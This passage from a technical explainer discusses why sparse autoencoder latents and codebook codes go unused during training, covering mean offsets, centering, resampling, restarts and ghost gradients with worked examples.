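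Rare codes are again the most at risk of going unused. The 410-million-parameter model trains on batches of 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 25,000 tokens. A code that matches one token in a million receives gradient about once every 40 batches, while the rest of the network changes at every batch.

Two other features of Tamkin and colleagues' training should limit this problem. They start from a pretrained model, whose activations presumably change less than a new model's, and they raise the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training. Huh and colleagues found that a vision transformer with a codebook collapsed without such a warmup.

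Two observations by Tamkin and colleagues fit the idea that codes lag behind the activations. Starting the codes from k-means did not help, as one would expect if the activations soon moved away from where they started. In a version that splits each MLP activation into 16 pieces with separate codebooks, a tenfold higher learning rate for the codes made training more stable and raised accuracy by 4 to 5%. Neither observation includes a count of live codes, so the support is weak.

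The effect of length on matching does not carry over to cosine similarity, though length could still matter indirectly. A code of length 10 has to move ten times as far as a code of length 1 to turn through the same angle, so long codes may be slower to follow the activations. Shrinkage doesn't carry over either, because Tamkin and colleagues train their codes by gradient descent instead of moving averages, and a code that shrank would keep its direction and therefore its cosine similarity to each activation.

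Finally, some codes go unused because there is nothing for them to represent. In the TokFSM model, the first MLP block runs in parallel with the attention heads, so it receives only the current token. The data contain ten digits, and with *k* = 1 each distinct input can select only one code. The block's 11 live codes are therefore about as many as it could use (the eleventh may belong to a start-of-sequence marker). No change to training would bring the other 9,989 into use.

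Spare codes may still help during training. Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with more codes than the model needed gave better accuracy than starting with fewer. A plausible reason is that with more random starting directions, some code is more likely to begin close to each group of activations, even if most of the others are never selected.

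## Why sparse autoencoder latents die

The language model stays frozen while an SAE trains, so the activations can't drift away from a latent as they can from a code. Many latents still die, and on some models most are dead before the first training step.

### Always negative or always outranked

A latent's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before the ReLU or TopK step. A latent is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every token, or if it is sometimes positive but never large enough to rank among the top *k*.

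In the earlier example with the activation (4, 3), latent 4 of the ReLU SAE has direction (−0.8, 0.6) and a bias of −0.5, so its pre-activation is −1.9. The ReLU outputs 0, and would still output 0 at −1.8 or −2.0, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to the latent's encoder row and bias. The gradient on the decoder column is also zero because it is proportional to the latent's value. If this happens on every token, the latent cannot learn.

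Suppose the TopK SAE has a fifth latent with direction (0.8, −0.6). Its pre-activation is 1.4, but with *k* = 2, TopK keeps only the two largest pre-activations, 4 and 3. The fifth latent outputs 0 and receives no gradient, although its pre-activation is positive. The same can happen to a latent in a JumpReLU SAE if its pre-activation stays below its threshold.

Without a remedy, a dead latent revives only if something else in the SAE changes. A change in the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ can shift every pre-activation, or the pre-activations of other latents can fall far enough to free a place in the top *k*.

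### The sparsity penalty and the ultralow-density cluster

In a ReLU SAE, the L1 penalty can turn a live latent into an always-negative one. Suppose a latent has value *z* and a unit-length decoder column *d*, and the other latents leave a part *r* of the activation unexplained. The terms of the loss that depend on *z* are

$$\|r - z\,d\|_2^2 + \lambda z,$$

which is smallest at $z = d \cdot r - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. The latent is worth keeping active only where its column matches the unexplained part by more than λ/2. Early in training the columns are nearly random, so many latents fall short on most tokens where they fire, and each of those tokens pushes their pre-activations down. A latent that reaches zero everywhere before its column has found a useful direction gets no further gradient.

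In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan used this idea to explain the ultralow-density cluster, the group of very rarely active latents that Bricken and colleagues had found. They reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary notes, that these latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents put similar weight on those neurons but also high weight on others.

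They hypothesize that the cluster's latents never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever one fires, the gradient lowers its activation, which pushes its weights on most neurons toward zero. Its weights on the weakly active neurons behave differently because the SAE subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$ before encoding. Suppose such a neuron is close to 0 on nearly every token and its entry in $b_{\text{pre}}$ is 0.1. The encoder then receives about −0.1 from that neuron on those tokens, and a weight of 3 lowers the latent's pre-activation by about 0.3. The weight acts like a more negative bias, so training increases it in every failing latent.

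This would explain why the cluster's latents share an encoder direction, and why SAEs trained from different random starts learn the same one. It also fits the earlier replication, in which these latents' decoder columns pointed in many different directions, as expected if they had learned nothing.

Evidence is mixed on whether these latents are slowly dying. Bricken and colleagues found that more of them died with longer training, but in the replication the latents began to fire more often late in training.

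Bricken and colleagues also list conditions that seem to increase the number of dead latents: a high learning rate, small batches, too many training steps, and redundant data, such as many tokens from the same text. They don't report how much each one contributes.

### Latents that are dead from the start

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same design on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the SAEs had the same design, the differences had to come from the activations.

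In the layers with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation are large and nearly constant across all tokens. Write μ for the average activation and $w_i$ for a latent's encoder row. With all biases at zero, as at the start of training, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

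The shift is the same for every token, while the signal depends on the text. Suppose one entry is about 1,000 on every token and the others vary by about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on that entry, the entry subtracts about 10 from its pre-activation on every token, so the latent never fires. If the weight is +0.01, the entry adds about 10 and the latent fires on every token.

Simon and colleagues measure the offset by

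$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. From γ they derive the share of latents that will be always negative at the start:

1. Encoder rows start as random unit vectors. Across latents, the shift therefore follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of entries.
2. For each latent, the signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of roughly $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.
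3. Among *N* tokens, the largest signal is about *C* standard deviations above zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, *C* is about 4.26.
4. A latent is always negative if its shift is below $-C\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, because no signal is large enough to lift it above zero.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, which leaves

$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

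For a TopK SAE, the latent must also beat its competitors. When γ is large, the *k* latents with the largest shifts win on almost every token, so the bar is nearly constant. With *n* latents, the share that never reaches the top *k* is about

$$\Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

This share includes the always-negative latents. For *k* = 64 and *n* = 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42.

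| γ | Always negative | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | formula unreliable below γ = 3 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The always-negative share stops at 50% because a random row is equally likely to point toward the mean or away from it.

These deaths depend little on the size of the counting window. Raising *N* from 100,000 to 10 million tokens increases *C* only from 4.26 to 5.2, which lowers the always-negative share at γ = 5 from 20% to 15%. Most of these latents would still be counted as dead over a longer window, unlike working latents for rare concepts.

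On artificial data with a controlled offset, the observed death rates closely matched the formulas. Simon and colleagues then measured γ and initial death rates for 454 model-layer combinations. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top *k*.

Simon and colleagues normalize each token's activation before computing γ, because a few very long activations can inflate σ and hide the offset. Without this step, in one vision model, layers with higher γ tended to have fewer dead latents, the opposite of the prediction. The formula assumes that signals are roughly normal. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, enough to activate some latents predicted to be dead. Some layers of the protein models had 5–15%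 fewer always-negative latents than predicted.

### Slow recovery

Training can correct an offset, but the two kinds of dead latent recover at very different speeds. Simon and colleagues tracked both kinds on artificial data with γ = 20.

Most outranked latents revived within about 200,000 steps. The live latents that point toward the mean fire on every input, so they quickly learn to reconstruct the mean. Their activations first grow and then shrink, which lowers the activation needed to reach the top *k* and allows other latents to fire.

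Always-negative latents depend on $b_{\text{pre}}$ to revive. As this bias approaches μ, the SAE subtracts more of the offset and the latents' pre-activations rise. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, outranked latents revived almost as before, but always-negative ones never did.

The bias learns slowly. With γ at 5 or below, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it reached about 90% after 2 million steps, and at 30 or above only 50–70%, with 75–90% of latents still dead. Simon and colleagues give two reasons:

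- **Gradient size.** The gradient on an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, so it grows with the offset. The gradient on the bias doesn't.
- **Competition from live latents.** Once they reconstruct the mean, little error remains to move the bias. With all other weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training it reached 87% after a million.

Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute length of the mean, while the initial death rate depends on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of their latents started dead, as the formula predicts. But AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times as long, and after the same amount of training, 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

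Recovery also kills some latents. When live latents shrink and free up places in the top *k*, some of them become always negative. At γ = 20, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals among outranked latents, and at γ = 30 they offset nearly all of them. The number of dead latents can therefore stay flat while many latents change state.

AuxK, the auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the SAE's errors, mainly prevents these new deaths. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so the outranked ones receive gradient that helps them stay above zero, but those that are always negative receive none. It doesn't speed up the bias's learning either. This explains why AuxK helps at moderate γ (roughly 10–20) but much less at 30 and above, where most always-negative latents were dead from the start.

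### What happens after centering

If the offset kills latents, subtracting it should keep them live. Simon and colleagues subtract it by starting $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the center of the activations instead of at zero, which is called mean-centering. The table gives the share of latents dead before training, at the layer where each model had the most dead latents after centering.

| Model | Data | Dead without centering | Dead with centering |
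|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | text | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | text | 33% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | text | 68% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | proteins | 99% | 1% |
| ESM3 | proteins | 99% | 21% |
| DINOv3-7B | images | 75% | 24% |
| Evo1 | genomes | 96% | 73% |

The benefit of centering lasts through training. At a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead when training ended without centering, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering. The centered SAE also captured more known biological concepts.

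A few tokens with extremely long activations can pull the mean far from the typical token. In one layer of ModernBERT, starting the bias at the mean raised the share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Starting it at the geometric median, which extreme tokens barely affect, reduced the share to zero.

For language models, the offset is probably only part of the explanation. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, even though some latents were dead at the start. Bricken and colleagues initialized their bias at the geometric median in 2023 but still had dead latents and an ultralow-density cluster.

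Centering does not prevent the sparsity penalty from killing latents. Simon and colleagues trained a centered ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. No latents were dead at the start, but with a strong L1 penalty, about 80% died during training.

### Low-rank activations

Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, is the clearest case of dead latents that centering does not fix. About 58% of its latents were still dead after training, because 4 of the 4,096 directions in its activations contain 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those 4 directions have pre-activations that vary widely and often reach the top *k*, while the pre-activations of other latents barely vary.

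For example, suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. The pre-activation of a latent has a standard deviation of about 8 if its direction is (0.8, 0.6), but only about 1.4 if its direction is (0.1, 0.995). The second latent will rarely outrank many latents like the first, even with no offset.

Whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, reduced initial deaths to zero on Evo1 and every other model in the study. But it also changes what the SAE learns, because errors in directions that originally had little variance now count as much as errors in directions that had the most.

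Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, connect dead latents in language models to a milder form of the same problem. They measure effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the activations use, adjusted for uneven use. Attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

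They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries:

| Activation | Effective rank | Dead, *k* = 32 | Dead, *k* = 64 | Dead, *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
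| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs have far more dead latents in every layer. The share of latents that die falls in nearly every case when *k* rises, which is consistent with competition for places in the top *k*. Effective rank can't be the only factor, because the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank but death rates of 46% and 0.3% at *k* = 32.

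Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Active Subspace Initialization. It projects the SAE's random starting weights onto the directions in which the activations vary most, usually the top 768 of 4,096. On layer 15's attention output with *k* = 50, this reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,000 to 4, while AuxK left 55. It was less effective on layer 7, where about 5,300 latents stayed dead, and it made little difference on the residual stream.

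With a million latents, Active Subspace Initialization alone left more dead latents than AuxK did. Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to below 1%, compared with 87% for a plain TopK SAE, by also changing the optimizer to address stale momentum. The standard optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. While a latent is inactive, both averages decay toward zero. With the usual settings, one new gradient then moves a weight by about 3 times the learning rate, however small the gradient is. The weight keeps moving even if the latent is inactive on later steps, bringing the total movement to about 32 times the learning rate. A change this large can make the latent inactive again. The replacement, SparseAdam, updates a latent's weights and averages only when the latent is active.

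Wang and colleagues say that the causal link between low rank and dead latents is unresolved, and the results of Simon and colleagues suggest that rank may not be the main cause here. In their tests, centering left many latents dead at the start only when effective rank was below about 2% of the dimensions, far less than the 60% of attention outputs. (The two teams calculate effective rank slightly differently.)

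A mean offset could explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues' encoder does not subtract the mean, and its biases start at zero. Projecting its weights onto the active directions also removes any part of the mean that lies outside them, so their method might work partly by reducing the offset. Training centered SAEs on the same attention outputs would separate the two explanations.

### Correlated directions

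Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a different cause. They argue that when the dictionary's directions are strongly correlated, a small change in the activation can change which latents give the best sparse description under an L1 penalty. A single-layer encoder can't reproduce such abrupt changes, so some latents never become active.

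They tested this on artificial data with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions. When the directions were unrelated, few latents died. When all the directions shared a large component, 97.7% of latents died in a TopK SAE with *k* = 16. Their design, which adds a squared penalty and adjusts the L1 penalty for each latent, reduced this to 41%.

This result only weakly supports their explanation. The SAE with the most deaths was a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. If the directions were added with positive weights, as in an SAE, a common component would also give the activations a large mean, and this offset may have caused many of the deaths.

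On Llama 3.1 8B, 80–88% of the latents in their TopK SAEs were dead. Their design reduced this to 39–55%, but its reconstructions were worse. Their encoder doesn't subtract the mean either, so these experiments also don't separate the two causes.

### How the causes compare with those for codebooks

Starvation occurs in both methods. A TopK SAE latent that never has one of the *k* largest activations is in almost the same position as a code that is never among the *k* most similar to the input.

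Unlike SAE latents, codebook codes have to track activations that shift during training. *NSVQ* (2026) describes how this shift can reinforce itself in a VQ-VAE. When a code falls behind, the quantization error grows, and the straight-through estimator passes the effect of that error back to the encoder, which moves the activations again. An SAE's errors are not passed back to the language model, so a latent can lose its tokens only through changes within the SAE.

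The zero threshold and the sparsity penalty are specific to SAEs. A codebook always selects *k* codes, however poor the match, so a code with a negative cosine similarity can be selected if all the others are lower. The codebook loss also has no term that penalizes active codes.

A mean offset could affect both methods, although the evidence comes from SAEs. Ranking codes by cosine similarity is the same as ranking unit vectors by their dot product with the activation, so the TopK formula also applies to codes that start in random directions. A γ of 5 would leave about 99% of codes unselected at the start, given 10,000 codes, *k* = 8 and the 1.31-million-token evaluation set of Tamkin and colleagues. Layer normalization wouldn't prevent this, because it rescales each token separately and doesn't remove the average across tokens.

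The effect may be much smaller in practice. The 410-million-parameter model that Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned is Pythia-410M. In the layer of that model shown above, Simon and colleagues found only 10% of latents dead at the start. But they measured the residual stream, and the codebooks are on attention heads and MLP blocks, whose offsets could be larger. A codebook also has no shared bias to absorb an offset, so either fine-tuning would have to shrink the offset in the activations, or a code would have to represent it and take up one of the *k* places on every token.

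## Replacing dead units: restarts and resampling

A dead unit receives no gradient, so the most direct remedy is to overwrite its weights during training, usually with a vector copied from the data. SAE researchers call this resampling, and codebook researchers call it a restart or a reset.

### Resampling in sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs for a million steps on batches of 8,192 activations. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they carried out the following procedure:

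1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations.
2. Run the SAE on 819,200 random inputs and record the loss on each.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the input to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder column.
5. Scale the same input to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder rows, and make it the latent's encoder row. Set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
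6. Reset the optimizer's state for every weight and bias that changed.

Squaring the loss in step 3 directs the dead latents toward inputs that the SAE represents badly. Suppose 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. Sampling uniformly picks the high-loss input 1% of the time, sampling in proportion to the loss picks it 9% of the time, and sampling in proportion to the squared loss picks it 50% of the time. Always picking the worst input would give every dead latent the same direction.

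Step 5 keeps the new latent from disrupting the reconstruction. In the earlier example, the ReLU SAE reconstructs (4, 3) as (3.5, 2.5). Suppose resampling assigns this input to a dead latent, so that its decoder column becomes (0.8, 0.6). The live encoder rows have length 1, so the new row has length 0.2.

| New encoder row | Latent's value on (4, 3) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
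| None (latent still dead) | 0 | (3.5, 2.5) | 0.5 |
| (0.16, 0.12), length 0.2 | 1 | (4.3, 3.1) | 0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.6), length 1 | 5 | (7.5, 5.5) | 18.5 |

The decoder column is a copy of the whole input, most of which the live latents already reconstruct. With a full-length encoder row, the new latent would add the input a second time. It would also disturb many other reconstructions, because its zero bias lets it fire on any input with even a small positive component along its encoder direction.

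Step 6 clears the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight. According to the documentation for AI Safety Foundation's *Adam Optimizer with a reset method*, these averages become incorrect when someone edits the weights by hand. The reset probably changes little in this procedure, because with Adam's usual settings the averages fall almost to zero during 12,500 silent steps. It matters more for methods that replace a unit after a short silence.

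Averages near zero also make a latent's first updates unusually large. Lowering the learning rate for a while after resampling should help.

### How well resampling works

Bricken and colleagues found that their procedure lowered the total loss and produced more latents in the frequently firing group, nearly all of which are interpretable. It worked better than either leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. They give no figures for these comparisons and describe the support for their training choices as intuition and anecdotal evidence.

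*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an outside replication on another one-layer language model, reached similar conclusions. It ranks resampling as the second most important part of training, after the width of the SAE. The main measure is how much of the language model's performance is preserved when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations, and this usually jumped at each resampling. The number of active latents also rose sharply but soon fell back to slightly above its earlier level, as expected from new latents that start with a zero bias.

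In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, ordinary random reinitialization preserved much less of the model's performance than a version of the procedure above. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raising it again over 1,000 steps improved results further, but by a smaller amount. Most of these runs used only 245 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Bricken and colleagues, and the post doesn't report how many latents were dead at the end.

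Resampling can destabilize training. Bricken and colleagues saw sudden spikes in the loss, and training diverged when they resampled too often. Even with resampling, 4% of the latents in their main SAE were dead when training ended. They resampled only during the first tenth of training, so more latents could die in the remaining 900,000 steps.

The procedure also misses most of the ultralow-density cluster. In one of their SAEs, latents in this cluster typically fire about once per 10 million activations. Such a latent fires about ten times in the 102 million activations that step 1 examines, so it has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of counting as dead. A much shorter window would catch more of these latents, but it would also overwrite working latents for rare concepts.

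In January 2024, Anthropic reported that larger SAEs have a larger share of dead latents, and that more than half can easily be dead in very large SAEs despite resampling. Its researchers had by then developed ghost gradients to replace resampling. They did not explain why resampling falls short in very large SAEs, but there are three possible reasons, based on how it works.

- **Too few inputs.** If half the latents in an SAE with 33.6 million latents were dead, step 3 would copy each of the 819,200 inputs about 20 times on average. Many new latents would start as duplicates. A larger sample would help, at a higher cost.
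- **Extreme tokens.** Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation ten times as long as the others, and the SAE's relative error is the same on every token. The long activation then has 100 times the squared error and, ignoring the sparsity penalty, 10,000 times the squared loss. These rare tokens would receive about 91% of the draws. Dividing each loss by the squared length of the activation would prevent this.
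- **A shared offset.** When the average activation is long compared with the variation around it, all inputs point in similar directions. At γ = 5, the ratio measured by Simon and colleagues, two typical inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Latents copied from them would be nearly identical and would fire on almost every token. Subtracting the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ from each input before copying it should largely fix this, provided the bias is close to the mean.

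A resampled latent may also learn slowly if it starts from a rare kind of input. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that infrequent activation slows ordinary gradient-based learning of a latent's direction. Resampling gives the latent a better starting point but doesn't make it fire more often.

### Restarts in codebooks

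Codebook methods usually check for dead codes throughout training instead of at a few fixed steps. This makes sense because, as the encoder changes, its outputs can move away from a well-placed code at any time.

Zhang and colleagues use random restarts in a model that turns protein structures into sequences of codes. They keep a running average of how many times per batch the model selects each of its 8,192 codes. When a code's average falls below 2, they replace the code with a random encoder output from the current batch. Random choice favors common kinds of input, since it ignores how well the codebook already represents them.

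In the earlier k-means example, moving code 3 from (−2, −2) to the activation (4, 0) makes it the nearest code to that activation. The mean squared error falls immediately from 1.31 to 1.11, and further training can reduce it to 0.5.

A codebook trained by moving averages needs one more step, because it recomputes each code as *m*/*N* from its stored sum and count after every batch. Suppose code 3 has *N* = 1 and *m* = (−2, −2), with a decay rate of 0.99. If a restart changes only the code itself and the code then wins (4, 0) once, the next update gives

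$$c = \frac{0.99\,(-2,-2) + 0.01\,(4,0)}{0.99 + 0.01} = (-1.94,\,-1.98).$$

The code is almost back to its starting position, so Zhang and colleagues also reset the stored statistics. This serves the same purpose as resetting Adam's averages in an SAE.

Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, reset rarely used codes in an image model. If a code is selected too few times over the last 10 batches, they replace it with an average of recent encoder outputs. They tried thresholds from 1 to 5 selections and found that 2 worked best. The resets improved reconstruction in both architectures they compared.

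An average of encoder outputs can be a worse starting point for a code than a single output. The four activations in the k-means example have a mean of (2.5, 2.5), but each is closer to code 1 or code 2 than to that point, so a code placed there would not be assigned any of them. Averaging over a smaller group of similar outputs would avoid the problem.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* applies error-based resets to a codebook of 400 codes for the hidden states of language models. When a code goes unselected for more than 100 training steps, the method can replace it with one of the encoder outputs in the current batch that lie farthest from their assigned codes.

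This rule always takes the worst cases, so it is more exposed to outliers than the random draws in SAE resampling. Two other design choices limit the effect of outliers. The method replaces at most two codes per step, so nearby outputs can be reassigned to the new codes before the next replacement. Layer normalization also keeps the encoder outputs at similar lengths, so a few very long activations can't dominate the errors.

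Besides restarts, another response to collapse in codebooks for language models is to add loss terms. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) trains codebooks on a frozen model's hidden states with two extra terms, one that discourages reliance on a few codes and one that penalizes similarity between codes. The second term can push an unused code away from the others, but not specifically toward the data.

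### Evidence for restarts

The models that use restarts have high utilization. On test proteins, Zhang and colleagues measured 98.9% utilization and a perplexity equal to 87% of the codebook size. Utilization in six other protein models ranged from 28% to 98%, but they differ in many ways besides restarts. In the comparisons reported in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, 397 to 399 of the 400 codes had tokens assigned to them after training.

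Experiments that switch restarts off provide better evidence, though the effects are modest or hard to isolate. Zhang and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of 0.84 ångströms for the full model, 1.42 without random code masking, and 1.45 without restarts. If the model without restarts also lacked masking, restarts reduced the error by only 0.03. Removing restarts would then have had a larger effect on the error in newly generated proteins, which rose from 5.97 to 6.55.

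*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* tests how often the language model RoBERTa changes its prediction when researchers remove the assigned concept's direction from its final representation. On news articles, the rate was 87.9% with restarts and 83.4% without. The paper doesn't report the number of live codes without restarts, so it is unclear how many of the 400 codes would have died otherwise. The codes also start spread out across the data, which should itself reduce the number that die.

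High utilization doesn't guarantee that the codes are distinct. Zhang and colleagues compared each code with its closest neighbor and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Some crowding is unavoidable because each code has only 8 entries, but the result shows that a restart can add a live code that differs little from existing ones.

### Grace periods

A new code has no record of use, so a rule that looks only at past selections could declare it dead again immediately. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by setting its running count to 20 when they replace it, well above the threshold of 2. Even if the code wins nothing, the count takes *t* updates to reach the threshold, where

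$$20 \times 0.99^t = 2, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 10}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 229.$$

If the count started at 2, the code would fall below the threshold at the next update. The settings Zhang and colleagues tried give grace periods of about 22 to 436 updates.

A higher starting count gives the code a longer grace period before it can be replaced, but also makes it move more slowly, so it is more likely to fall behind a changing encoder. If a code wins two encoder outputs in a batch, it moves about 1% of the way toward their average when its count is 2, but only 0.1% when its count is 20.

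The threshold also matters after the grace period ends. Each training batch contains 64 proteins with at most 256 positions each, or at most 16,384 encoder outputs for 8,192 codes. Codes therefore average at most two selections per batch, which equals the threshold. If the count covers the whole batch, a code that is consistently selected once per batch will fall below the threshold after about 290 updates and be replaced. The rule would then replace many working codes along with the dead ones, which may help explain why the codes are used so evenly.

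Bricken and colleagues give resampled latents 12,500 steps to adjust before their activity counts. After resampling at step 25,000, they check again for dead latents at step 50,000 but look only at the previous 12,500 steps.

### The methods compared

The weaknesses marked "possible" in this table are inferences from how the methods work.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Reyhanian and Wiskott | *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* |
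|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | SAE latent | Code | Code | Code |
| Trigger | No activity for 12,500 steps, checked four times | Running count below 2 | Too few selections in 10 batches | No selections for over 100 steps |
| Source of new vector | Input drawn by squared loss | Random encoder output | Average of recent encoder outputs | Encoder output with one of the largest errors |
| Also reset | Encoder row, bias and optimizer state | Moving-average statistics | None described | None described |
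| Extra cost | Four passes over 819,200 inputs, equal to 400 batches in total | Very low, since training already keeps the counts | Record of recent selections and outputs | Very low, since the lookup already gives the errors |
| Weakness | Loss spikes; over half of latents dead in very large SAEs | Possible replacement of working codes | Possible placement between groups of data | Possible attraction to outliers |

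### Newer SAEs and transformer codebooks

The resampling results above come from ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Newer designs would need a modified procedure, because the short encoder row that protects a ReLU SAE could leave a TopK latent dead. In the earlier TopK example, the two live latents have values of 4 and 3 on the activation (4, 3). A resampled latent with a value of 1 would not reach the top two, so it would receive no gradient from the input it was copied from.

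A JumpReLU SAE has a similar problem if the new latent's value doesn't exceed its threshold, so resampling would have to reset the threshold too. Matryoshka SAEs often use a variant of TopK, which raises the same problem. They also train nested dictionaries, in which the first group of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, then the first two groups together, and so on. A new latent in the first group would therefore affect every reconstruction, while one in the last group would affect only the full one.

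Tamkin and colleagues describe no restart step in their paper on transformer codebooks. Restarts should revive their dead codes, because a code copied from an activation has a cosine similarity of 1 with it and is certain to be selected for it. But with *k* above 1, the new code also displaces one that was already contributing. In the earlier codebook example, the codes (3, 0) and (0, 3) reconstruct (4, 3) as (3, 3), with a squared error of 1. A new code at (4, 3) would displace (0, 3), giving an output of (7, 3) and an error of 9. Halving the new code's length would reduce the error to 3.25, which is still more than the original 1. Copying only the part of the activation that the other selected codes leave unexplained might work better, but the resulting code might not match the activation closely enough to be selected.

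The window would also have to be much longer than in the image model. With *k* = 1 and the 410-million-parameter model's batches of about 25,000 tokens, a code for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens has a 78% chance of going unselected for 10 batches and a 9% chance for 100. Frequent restarts would therefore keep overwriting codes for rare concepts. In the first MLP block of the TokFSM model, where 11 codes already cover the distinct inputs, restarts would only add duplicate codes.

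## Training dead units directly: ghost gradients and auxiliary losses

Resampling overwrites a dead latent's weights in a single step. Researchers can instead add a loss term that gives dead latents a gradient even while they output zero, so that gradient descent moves their weights gradually. Because the term applies throughout training, it can also act on latents that die late.

### Ghost gradients step by step

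Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic introduced ghost gradients in January 2024 as an improvement on resampling. Write $u_i$ for the pre-activation of latent *i* and $d_i$ for its decoder column. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. Run the SAE as usual and record the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
2. Run the SAE again using only the dead latents, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens. Replace the ReLU with an exponential, so that their combined output is $g = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} e^{u_i} d_i$.
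3. Multiply *g* by a factor *s* that makes it half as long as the residual. Treat *s* as a constant when computing gradients.
4. Compute the squared error $\|e - s\,g\|_2^2$.
5. Multiply this error by another constant, so that it equals the ordinary reconstruction loss.
6. Add the result to the total loss.

The exponential has a nonzero slope where the ReLU is flat. At a pre-activation of −1.9, its output and slope are both about 0.15. Its output is also always positive and grows only if the pre-activation rises. If the second pass used the raw value of −1.9 instead, the SAE could reduce the error by pointing the decoder column away from the residual and making the value more negative, which would leave the latent dead.

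Scaling the dead latents' output to half the residual's length makes it too small. If the output points toward the residual, the error falls as the output grows, so the gradient raises the pre-activations. The method repeats this scaling at every step, so the upward push continues. The rescaling in step 5 keeps the push in proportion to the rest of the loss as the residual shrinks during training.

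The push is not always upward, however. With a single dead latent whose decoder column makes an angle θ with the residual, gradient descent changes the pre-activation in proportion to

$$d \cdot (e - s\,g) = \|e\|\left(\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

This is positive only if θ is below 60 degrees. In the earlier example, the ReLU SAE reconstructs (4, 3) as (3.5, 2.5), leaving a residual of (0.5, 0.5). The table shows two possible dead latents separately, each with a pre-activation of −1.9.

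| | Column (0.6, 0.8) | Column (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Angle with the residual | 8° | 98° |
| Output after the exponential | 0.15 | 0.15 |
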